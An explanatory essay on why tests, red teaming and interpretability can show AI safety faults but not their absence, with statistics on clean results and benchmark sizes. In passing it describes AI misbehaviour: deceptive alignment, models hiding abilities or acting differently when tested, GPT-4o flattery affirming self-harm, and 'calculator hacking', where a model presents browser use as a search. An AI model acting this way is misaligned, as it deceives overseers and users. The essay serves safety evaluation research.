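# Inspecting AI systems for safety without guaranteeing it: what diagnostic tools are worth

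## What inspection, assurance and guarantee mean

Before a company releases a large AI model, its staff, and sometimes outsiders, examine the model for faults that could harm people. They ask it standard questions, try to provoke it into misbehaving, study the numbers inside it while it runs, and keep watching it after release. Any such procedure is an inspection method, or diagnostic tool, which examines a trained AI system for safety faults and may miss some of them. According to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), risk assessments now determine whether systems that cost billions of dollars are used at all. Its glossary defines an AI model as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, and an AI system as one or more models together with whatever surrounds them, such as a user interface or a content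 filter.

Take one model, a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines, and three claims about it.

An inspection can establish in an afternoon that an assistant produced a harmful answer. For example, a transcript might show that someone asked about a dose and the assistant gave a dangerous one.

The claim "It does so in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses" is about a rate, which no single transcript can show. Supporting it requires a sample that resembles real use, a reliable count of the harmful answers, and some reason for outsiders to believe both. To provide assurance, the developer must also argue that this rate is tolerable for the assistant's intended job. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, backed by an argument and evidence that others can check.

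"It never will." Only a guarantee supports that, meaning a proof that a stated property holds in every case the proof covers.

Lowering the rate in the second claim does not turn it into the third. An assistant that holds a million conversations a day could meet the 1-in-1,000 standard and still give hundreds of harmful answers daily. The first claim does not refute the second, because one dangerous dose disproves "never" but not "fewer than 1 in 1,000".

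Writers do not all use these words this way. For Singapore AISI, assurance is the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" for checks on a developer's procedures and technology together, and "audit" for checks on the technology alone. It acknowledges that earlier authors made the distinction differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on the leading AI companies, treats a level of assurance as the auditor's degree of confidence in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle reach high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Treating assurance as a matter of degree is useful for judging tools, because one can then ask how much of it a given inspection supplies. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now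 Demands* (2026) uses the term "fragile assurance" for methods that are informative but short of evidence, and that regulators and companies routinely treat as more conclusive than they are.

### Presence and absence

Inspection can easily establish the first claim but cannot establish the third, for a reason that was known before modern AI. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, a set of notes on how to build reliable programs, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1969) wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!"

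In the notes, the line is a corollary of an argument about a piece of hardware, though people usually quote it alone. Dijkstra's university had bought a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each factor can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, roughly 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

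The circuit would therefore perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its whole working life. Dijkstra still insisted that every one be correct, because nobody knows in advance which few it will have to perform. Likewise, the developer of the medicines assistant cannot say which questions people will ask next year, and so wants good behaviour on every possible question, including the overwhelming majority that nobody will ever ask.

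A little logic makes the asymmetry exact. Let x stand for any situation the model could meet, and let H(x) mean that the model gives a harmful answer in x. The claim that a fault is present is an "exists" claim:

∃x H(x)

One example proves it. The claim that no fault is present is a "for all" claim:

∀x ¬H(x)

This claim negates the first. One example refutes it, but proving it would take the complete set of examples. Ten thousand good answers prove only that those ten thousand situations are fine. The claim about rates is that the probability of H(x) is below 1/1,000 for an x drawn from D, the mix of situations that arises in actual use. Samples do provide evidence about this claim, and statistics can measure how strong that evidence is. But the probability depends on D, and someone who wants a harmful answer does not draw questions at random from it.

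*NLG Evaluation* (2026), a survey of how researchers assess systems that generate text, distinguishes testing for safety from testing for performance. A performance test usually concerns the average case, so a representative sample is enough. A safety test concerns the worst case and behaviour under attack, so the tester has to look for misbehaviour everywhere, including in edge cases.

There is one exception to Dijkstra's remark. The software writer Hillel Wayne points out, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, that if a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, testing every one of them proves it correct. A language model, a model trained to continue text, also accepts finitely many inputs because its prompts have a maximum length, but there are far too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 prompts of just ten fragments,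 compared with about 10^16 inputs for Dijkstra's multiplier. Most chat assistants also pick their words partly at random, so one good answer to a prompt does not show that the assistant will always answer that prompt well.

Official findings reflect this asymmetry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models gave such help, but they could no longer argue that the models did not, and they treated that as reason enough to act. Singapore AISI makes the more general point that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Its example is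 OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose tests in April 2025 reportedly missed a degree of flattery that led the model to affirm unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm, in some users.

A negative test result can also have more than one explanation. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook from a French centre for AI safety, recalls that the language model GPT-4 at first appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft, but played it once researchers had built suitable software around it. The early failures came from the testers' method. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a further possibility for safety tests. A negative result on a test for situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability and did not act on it.

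A harmful answer proves that a fault exists only if the person or program that judged it harmful was right. This weakness in positive findings is smaller than the one in negative findings, because people can recheck the transcript of an answer but have nothing to recheck for questions nobody asked.

### Why nobody can read a neural network line by line

Dijkstra argued that sampling cannot establish a mechanism's correctness as long as the examiner treats it as a black box, so the examiner must reason from its internal structure. He turned this into advice for programmers in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* (1972). He said that testing is a very effective way to find bugs but "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that there are none. He advised programmers to develop a program and its proof of correctness together, and to write only programs that a human mind can manage.

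A trained neural network meets neither condition. Its developers write a fairly short program that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. A training procedure then adjusts those numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit the training data and the developers' feedback. A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone with access can read the program and every weight, but the program would be the same for a safe model and a dangerous one. The models differ in their weights, where no line corresponds to "refuse to state a lethal dose" and no comment explains what a given number is for, so an examiner can only partly work out what the weights do.

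Checking a program line by line also requires a statement of what it should do, and "gives no harmful answers" has no agreed formal definition. Engineers in older industries partly address this by drawing up a complete list of hazards before operation begins. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls such a list infeasible for AI, because new capabilities and risks are discovered only in tests that resemble deployment.

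### Understanding a part and searching the whole

Researchers can still try to learn the language of the weights piece by piece. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), addresses how far partial success would take them. It distinguishes two strengths of what Hubinger calls inspection transparency, which means understanding a model by examining it after training. The distinction applies Dijkstra's asymmetry to the inside of a model.

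Best-case inspection transparency means picking some piece of the model and understanding it. A typical question is what a particular attention head does. A model has many attention heads, which are small units that carry information from one word of a text to another. "Best case" means that the investigator may study whichever parts prove understandable, not that the model is behaving well. Worst-case inspection transparency means being able to say whether a given property exists anywhere in the model.

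"This neuron detects cats" is a claim about one neuron, while "some neuron detects cats" is a claim about the whole network. An investigator can prove the second claim by finding one such neuron, but can disprove it only by covering the whole network. Safety depends on a negative result of this kind, which would show that the model has no mechanism anywhere for deceiving its users.

Hubinger does not think that solving the weaker kind, on its own, "does much to directly solve alignment", the task of making an AI's behaviour and goals match what people intended. He worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model looks aligned because it is playing along with its training. Such deception might sit in the parts of the model that researchers understand, but it might as easily sit in the parts they do not, or in the way that well-understood parts interact. Even if developers found the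 deception and trained it away, they could not tell whether they had removed it or only hidden it from their tools, unless the tools still worked after the model had been trained against them. Hubinger writes that alignment is "primarily a worst-case property". It requires that no part of the model be dangerous, and the safety of any one part is weak evidence for that.

A formula in Dijkstra's notes supports the same conclusion. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the chance that the whole is correct is about p^N. With a thousand components at 99.9 per cent each, that chance is only 37 per cent. The formula assumes that components fail independently, which may not be true of the parts of a neural network, so it doesn't give an estimate for any real model. But it does show how quickly confidence that every part is correct falls as the number of parts grows.

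Hubinger bases his conclusion on argument rather than experiment, and he doesn't dismiss best-case work. He puts it at the root of his tree, as probably necessary for everything above it and the most tractable work at the time. He also expects it to speed up other safety research by showing why a model gives bad answers. His argument is that even if the parts of a model we understand are harmless, we can't conclude that the whole model is. Inspecting those parts can still reveal faults.

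### The families of tools

*Benchmarks* are tests with fixed tasks and fixed scoring. They yield rates, but only for those tasks, which may resemble real use closely or hardly at all.

*Red teaming* means deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to make a system misbehave. It directly targets "exists" claims and finds many failures. Singapore AISI cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cautions that practitioners have not agreed on the scope of such exercises or on how to assess them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that programs now make many of the attempts, which has widened the range of attacks and made them easier to repeat. It also calls for more robust automated judges and periodic human checks on their verdicts.

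In an *automated audit*, an AI model does the investigator's work. It invents scenarios, holds long conversations with the model being examined, and flags suspicious transcripts for people to read.

*Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal computations. One of its simplest tools is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to detect a single property, such as whether a statement is false.

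*Monitoring in use* examines a system's inputs, outputs or activations after release, so that operators can step in. It covers the real mix of uses instead of a guess at it, but some of the faults it finds will already have reached a user.

Any of these can show that the medicines assistant has a fault. Benchmarks and monitoring can also help support a claim about how often it fails, but none of the five can establish that it will never fail. The remaining questions are how much we can learn from a fallible inspection, especially one that finds nothing, and whether building these tools is useful safety research if they can never provide a guarantee.

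## What a clean test result shows

Suppose the developer of the medicines assistant asks it 520 questions and finds no harmful answers. (AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520.) This is a clean result, meaning the inspection found no fault. It makes high failure rates implausible, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

### The rule of three

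Let p be the assistant's failure rate, the probability that a question draws a harmful answer. The calculation needs two assumptions. The questions must be independent trials, so that for a given p the result of one gives no hint about the next. They must also come from the same mix of questions that people will ask after release. A single question then passes with probability 1 − p, and all n of them pass with probability

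(1 − p)^n

At a failure rate of 1%, a run of 520 questions would come back clean only about once in 190 attempts, so a developer who sees a clean run can reasonably discard that rate. By convention, statisticians working at 95% confidence discard every rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left standing solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, which gives the "rule of three" its name, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, because drug trials that record no serious side effects raise the same problem.

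For 520 questions, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. An assistant used a million times a day could fail at that rate and give about 5,700 harmful answers daily. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. "95% confidence" means that if the rate were any higher than the bound, the chance of a clean run would have been less than one in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

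The bound is inversely proportional to the number of questions. Getting it below one in a million takes three million consecutive clean answers. One harmful answer among the 520 would raise it to about 0.9%.

### How far a clean sheet should change a belief

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release usually has some opinion of the model already and wants to know how much a test should shift it. The quantity for that is the likelihood ratio: how probable the result is if the system is unsafe, divided by how probable it is if the system is safe. Bayes' rule makes the update a multiplication:

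odds of "unsafe" after the test = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio of 0.5 halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a clean sheet. Let an unsafe model fail at rate p_u and an acceptable one at a lower rate p_s. The first passes all n questions with probability (1 − p_u)^n and the second with probability (1 − p_s)^n. Dividing gives

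Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Kaur sets p_s at half of p_u in the examples because a 50% reduction in harm is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. With p_u at 1%, each clean answer multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. The odds halve after 138 clean answers and fall tenfold after 458. All 520 together multiply the odds by 0.07, so a regulator who began at 50:50 would end at about a 7% chance that the model is the unsafe one.

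The same 520 clean answers are weak evidence when the harm is rarer. If an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 questions and an acceptable one once in 2,000, both would probably pass the test, the unsafe model 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77%. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.77, so a clean result lowers the regulator's estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to about 44%.

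Solving the formula for n gives the size of test needed to reach a chosen ratio τ (tau), where r stands for p_s/p_u:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)]

The table below gives the sizes Kaur calculates from it, again with r at one half, and the chance that an unsafe model passes a 520-question test.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Chance it passes 520 questions | Questions to cut that chance below 5% | Questions to halve the odds | Questions to cut the odds tenfold | Questions to cut the odds a hundredfold |
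|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The paper is a preprint by a single author, Kaur, at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group, so its credibility depends on whether the derivations hold. They do, since recalculating the table from the formula gives the same values. Kaur claims no new mathematics and credits the bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Her contribution is to treat the formula as a limit on what a developer may claim, which the developer can calculate before testing.

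Which column applies depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would cost L times as much as delaying a good one, the expected-cost rule is to release only when the odds of "unsafe" have fallen to 1/L. The test must therefore supply a ratio of at most

τ = 1/(L × odds before)

The last column applies to a regulator who starts from even odds and sets L at 100. If an unsafe model commits the harm once in 100 uses, the regulator needs 915 clean answers, and several existing test sets are nearly that large. If it commits the harm once in 10,000 uses, the regulator needs more than 92,000.

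Because every testing budget is limited, the formula gives a failure rate below which clean results are of little use. Kaur takes 100,000 independent questions as the most that anyone could feasibly run. At a failure rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, a perfect score on a test that size halves the odds that the model is unsafe. For any rarer harm, it reduces the odds by less than half. This boundary depends on the inputs, though changing them doesn't help the developer much. Comparing the unsafe model with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, lowers the boundary only to about 0.7 in 100,000. Requiring a hundredfold reduction in the odds instead of a halving raises it to about 9 in 100,000.

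The real rates of help with biological or chemical weapons are disputed and largely unmeasured, so Kaur does not claim that they fall below the boundary. If they do, she argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for those harms and look for other kinds of evidence. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as harmful could also help by raising the observed rate, perhaps enough for a feasible test to detect the harm.

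### One failure against 519 passes

It is tempting to conclude that failures are always stronger evidence than passes. They are when the question is whether a fault exists, but for a claim about rates the comparison is less one-sided. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in n questions is

Λ₁ = (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n−1)

If a safe model fails a question half as often as an unsafe one (p_s = p_u/2), one failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while passes on the other n − 1 questions lower them. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With 520 questions and a p_u of 1 in 1,000, a clean result gives 0.375 bits of evidence for safety, and a result with one failure gives 0.625 bits against it. The two are equally strong when p_u is about 1.33 in 1,000, and at higher rates the clean result is the stronger evidence.

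This result needs care at higher failure rates. At 2 in 1,000, a clean result gives about 0.75 bits of evidence for safety, and one failure gives about 0.25 bits against it. Above about 2.67 in 1,000, even one failure in 520 counts towards safety, because an unsafe model would probably produce more. Kaur notes this reversal, but her summary that at 1% a clean result carries "1.4 times the evidence" of one observed harm can easily mislead, because both results favour safety at that rate. A clean result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe nearly fourteenfold, and a result with one failure cuts them almost sevenfold. The comparison only helps to tell which of two failure rates the model has, so it is no use to a developer who cannot tolerate even one dangerous answer.

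### Why a high attack success rate can be worthless

So far p has looked like a property of the model. What a tester actually observes is how often one procedure, with one way of scoring answers, gets harm out of the model, and a better procedure would give a different number for the same model. Kaur therefore restates the formula in terms of the procedure. Let q₁ be the probability that it finds a fault in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it reports one in a safe system. These are the procedure's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. A clean result over n independent repetitions then has the likelihood ratio

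[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

If red-teaming campaigns by skilled people succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a campaign that fails has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9. It lowers the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, or by 3.17 bits. With a fixed list of questions, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much, if an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 questions and a safe one half as often.

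Suppose instead that the campaign also "succeeds" against 90% of safe models, perhaps because its judge counts harmless answers as harmful. The ratio becomes 0.1/0.1, or 1, so an unsuccessful campaign gives no information about whether a model is safe, even though the success rate against unsafe models is still 90%. The value of red teaming as evidence depends on the difference between the two rates, and an attack success rate is only one of them.

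Rates of 0.9 and 0.85 fall in between: five unsuccessful campaigns of that kind supply 2.92 bits, less than one campaign at 0.9 and 0.1. (A caption in the preprint puts the difference between the two kinds at two orders of magnitude. Its own figures give a factor of about five per campaign.)

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula and did not measure them. To measure q₁, a tester must run the procedure on a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the fault, and count how often it finds the fault. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. Sensitivity has been measured for some audits of models with planted faults, which a later section covers. The false-positive rate is harder to measure because the tester needs a model that everyone accepts as safe.

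Trials are also easy to miscount. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each in response to the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages are not independent. A second trial requires a different operator who starts again with nothing carried over. Entering the hundred messages in the formula as n = 100 would overstate the evidence, measured in bits, by a factor of a hundred.

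In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use measurement theory from the social sciences to work out when two attack success rates can be compared. The underlying quantities must be comparable, and the observed rates must measure them accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first requirement because studies define "success" differently. One team may count an attack as successful if its only attempt works, another if any of many attempts works. An attack that works once in 100 tries would score 1% under the first rule, and about 63% under the second with 100 tries. In their experiment with 100 malicious prompts, the single-attempt rate hardly changed over most of the range of randomness settings, while the best-of-many rate depended heavily on how many answers they drew. One model can therefore rank above another because the studies counted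 successes differently.

### How existing test sets measure up

Kaur applies the arithmetic to eight widely used test sets, without running any models. The only information the audit takes from each test set is the number of questions, and the harm rates are assumptions drawn from published estimates.

Seven of the eight sets contain at least 299 questions, so a model that fails 1% of the time would get through any one of them with no failures less than 5% of the time. None of the sets is large enough to meet that 5% threshold for a model that fails 1 time in 1,000. Such a model would show no failures on the 313 questions of StrongREJECT 73% of the time, and on AdvBench 59% of the time. Even on the largest set, a Chinese-language version of SafetyBench with 2,100 questions, it would show none 12% of the time.

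Comparing two models takes more questions than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often as its predecessor (0.5% against 1%), a developer needs about 3,700 questions for each model. The chance is 23% with AdvBench and 19% with HarmBench, which has 400 questions. Across the eight sets, it ranges from 15% for XSTest, which uses 250 harmless questions to find models that refuse too much, to 59% for SafetyBench, a multiple-choice quiz about safety. Kaur acknowledges that these two test something different, but includes them because developers cite them in support of the same kind of claim. Her conclusion is better supported for the sets designed to provoke harm.

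The figures are also generous, because they are calculated as if both assumptions behind the rule of three held. Test writers often produce questions in families from a common template, and a model that refuses one question in a family tends to refuse the others. With 25 questions to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, 520 questions carry roughly as much information as 150 independent ones. The assumption that test questions represent real use is even weaker. If the test omits the kind of question on which the model fails, a perfect score on any number of questions sets no upper limit on failures in deployment.

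Published results rarely let a reader make these corrections. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic issued with Claude 2 in 2023, which reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328. That puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But the testers drew five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the document does not say how many of those answers were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users. In a preliminary review of nine such disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found exact counts of both failures and trials for only one result.

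### When a dangerous capability counts as absent

Safety claims often take the form "the model cannot do X", where X might be carrying out a cyberattack unaided. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns such claims into a statistical test. The safety threshold, p₀, is the highest success rate on the dangerous task that policy can tolerate. The test's starting hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is at least p₀, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer may declare the capability absent only if the observed result, k successes in n independent trials, would be very unlikely under that hypothesis.

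When the model never succeeds (k = 0), the test is another form of the rule of three. With p₀ at 1% and a 5% risk of a false all-clear, the developer needs 299 trials without a success. If the model succeeds once, the developer can still conclude that its success rate is below 1%, but needs at least 473 trials.

A fixed number of trials can waste effort, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential version. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, a method from wartime quality control. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops as soon as the ratio crosses one of two preset limits, one for declaring the capability absent and one for giving up that claim. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same error guarantees. This saves substantial time when a task takes an AI agent hours and needs an expert to grade it.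 A threshold ten times lower still takes about ten times as many trials.

Testing many capabilities at once calls for a correction, because each test brings its own chance of a false all-clear. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest, and it divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With 20 capabilities, a permitted risk of 5% becomes 0.25% for each test, and the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of six.

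Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered, with too few trials to support that conclusion at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may have lacked the capabilities, but the trials could not rule them out. More trials would also not make up for poor elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do, as GPT-4's early failures at Minecraft illustrate.

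### The same limit in life-critical software

Aviation engineers met this problem three decades earlier, at far lower failure rates. A common target for failures that could destroy an airliner is less than one per billion flight hours. For a system that fails at random at a constant rate, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at three divided by the number of hours without failure. Supporting the target by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

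In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined apparent ways to avoid prohibitively long testing. One is to track how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate the trend, but they found that this also required excessive testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three should very rarely fail at once. But programmers working separately may still make the same mistakes on the same hard cases, and Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could establish independence at the level required. Multiplying the miss rates of several AI safeguards to estimate how often they will all miss the same problem also assumes independence.

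Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who begins with no strong view of a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it about an even chance of running another t hours without failing. The chance of it running a further s hours without failing is t/(t + s). Likewise, 520 clean answers from the medicines assistant justify about an even bet that the next 520 will be clean too. The chance that the next million will all be clean is about 1 in 1,900. Much higher confidence must come mostly from what a person believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that combining test results with other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, helps but is not enough to establish ultrahigh dependability.

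A developer can put a million questions to a language model in far less time than an aircraft needs to fly a million hours, so testing for failure rates of one in 100,000 is practical for chat assistants, as it never was for flight controls. But showing that a failure won't happen even once in billions of uses would still take an impractical number of tests, as it would for aircraft.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

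The 3/n limit applies when a tester draws questions at random and records only pass or fail. Since 2025, several groups have tried to get more information from each test.

A chat model picks its words partly at random, so a question that draws a safe answer today might draw a harmful one in 1% of repeats, or in one repeat out of a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. Two models can both pass 1,000 questions even if one came much closer to failing, and their elicitation probabilities show that difference.

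To make a forecast, researchers estimate the elicitation probability p of every question in a small test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, these points will lie close to a straight line for a wide class of distributions. Extending the line from the riskiest question in 1,000 gives an estimate for the riskiest in 100,000.

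The team, mostly at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

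Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a longer forecast would have required generating millions of questions. They also drew the test questions and the "deployment" questions from the same source, which would not match real use if attackers adapted to the model. They leave such shifts to later work.

Their method needs the elicitation probabilities, and estimating them by brute-force repetition takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harmful compliance a single answer per request can miss, using 313 harmful requests and five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share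 rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

They then estimate such probabilities cheaply through importance sampling. They first make an unsafe twin of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards compliance. The twin produces harmful answers often, and each one counts only in proportion to how likely the original model would have been to write it:

estimated risk = average of h(x) × P_original(x)/P_twin(x)

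Here x is an answer drawn from the twin, and h(x) is 1 if a judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. If the twin is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this weighting, 500 answers were enough to estimate risks near 1 in 10,000, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling.

This escapes Kaur's boundary, which assumes that every trial is an ordinary sample at the model's own failure rate. However, the tester must have the model's weights, and so far the evidence comes from small models answering single questions. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 brute-force samples per question. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, that many samples would contain one failure on average, so the researchers could not directly check their much smaller estimates. Small changes in wording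 also changed the results enormously. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated risk was 5 in a trillion as first written and 1.5 in 1,000 in the worst of 25 paraphrases. A precise estimate for one question is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to people who ask the same thing in their own words.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't need access to a model's weights. It approaches a rare event in stages. It finds, say, the most extreme tenth of responses, generates more prompts like the ones that produced them, and repeats. A probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes a product of three probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which a small sample can estimate. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate the chance of runaway responses from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the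 prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The behaviours they studied, excessive length and repetition, are also much easier to score than harm.

Researchers also want to generate realistic examples of a rare failure on demand. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for such generators, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until the behaviour appears, then training a copy of the model on the examples. That baseline needs real examples to start from, which testers lack for the rarest failures.

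OpenAI has tried to address the other assumption, that test questions resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write its own. Automated graders count the misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often it will occur after release. The same graders then examine real conversations after release, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5.

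This work also shows how to state a clean result properly. Before examining the data from GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at or above a rate of about 0.003%, and their audit found none. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 clean trials. A reader learns from this both what the testers looked for and how rare a fault they could have missed. However, the audit's sensitivity is still uncertain, because the evidence that it can catch new faults comes from one fairly common behaviour that it detected in hindsight.

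That behaviour, which the researchers call calculator hacking, also produced their worst forecast. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Averaged over all 20 categories, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better than that assumption in the categories whose rates changed substantially, where a forecast is most useful.

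OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Both accounts give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it, but a product with a million conversations a day would produce it about once every ten days.

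## Why tests miss faults that are there

Testers who asked enough questions would eventually see a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Other faults can go undetected however many questions they ask, because the testers fail to draw out what the model can do, ask different questions from the ones people ask, or score the answers wrongly, or because the model recognises the test and acts differently.

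### Weak elicitation

CyberSecEval 2 is a benchmark that tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. In its early results, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% over several attempts.

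*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this case to argue that a test can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model may fail a task only because of the testers' method, as GPT-4 did with Minecraft. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's limit, and further training, new tools or a few examples in the prompt may let the model do a task it used to fail.

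Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought misuse was easier to assess than misalignment. For misuse, testers only need to find what human attackers could get the model to do, so if they are better at this than the attackers, their failure to find a danger is some evidence that attackers would fail too. But a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart also saw no way, even in theory, to measure a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it can do. And they doubted that testing current models could give warning of dangers in future ones, because the weaker "precursor" abilities that developers hope to see first might appear at the same time as the dangerous ones.

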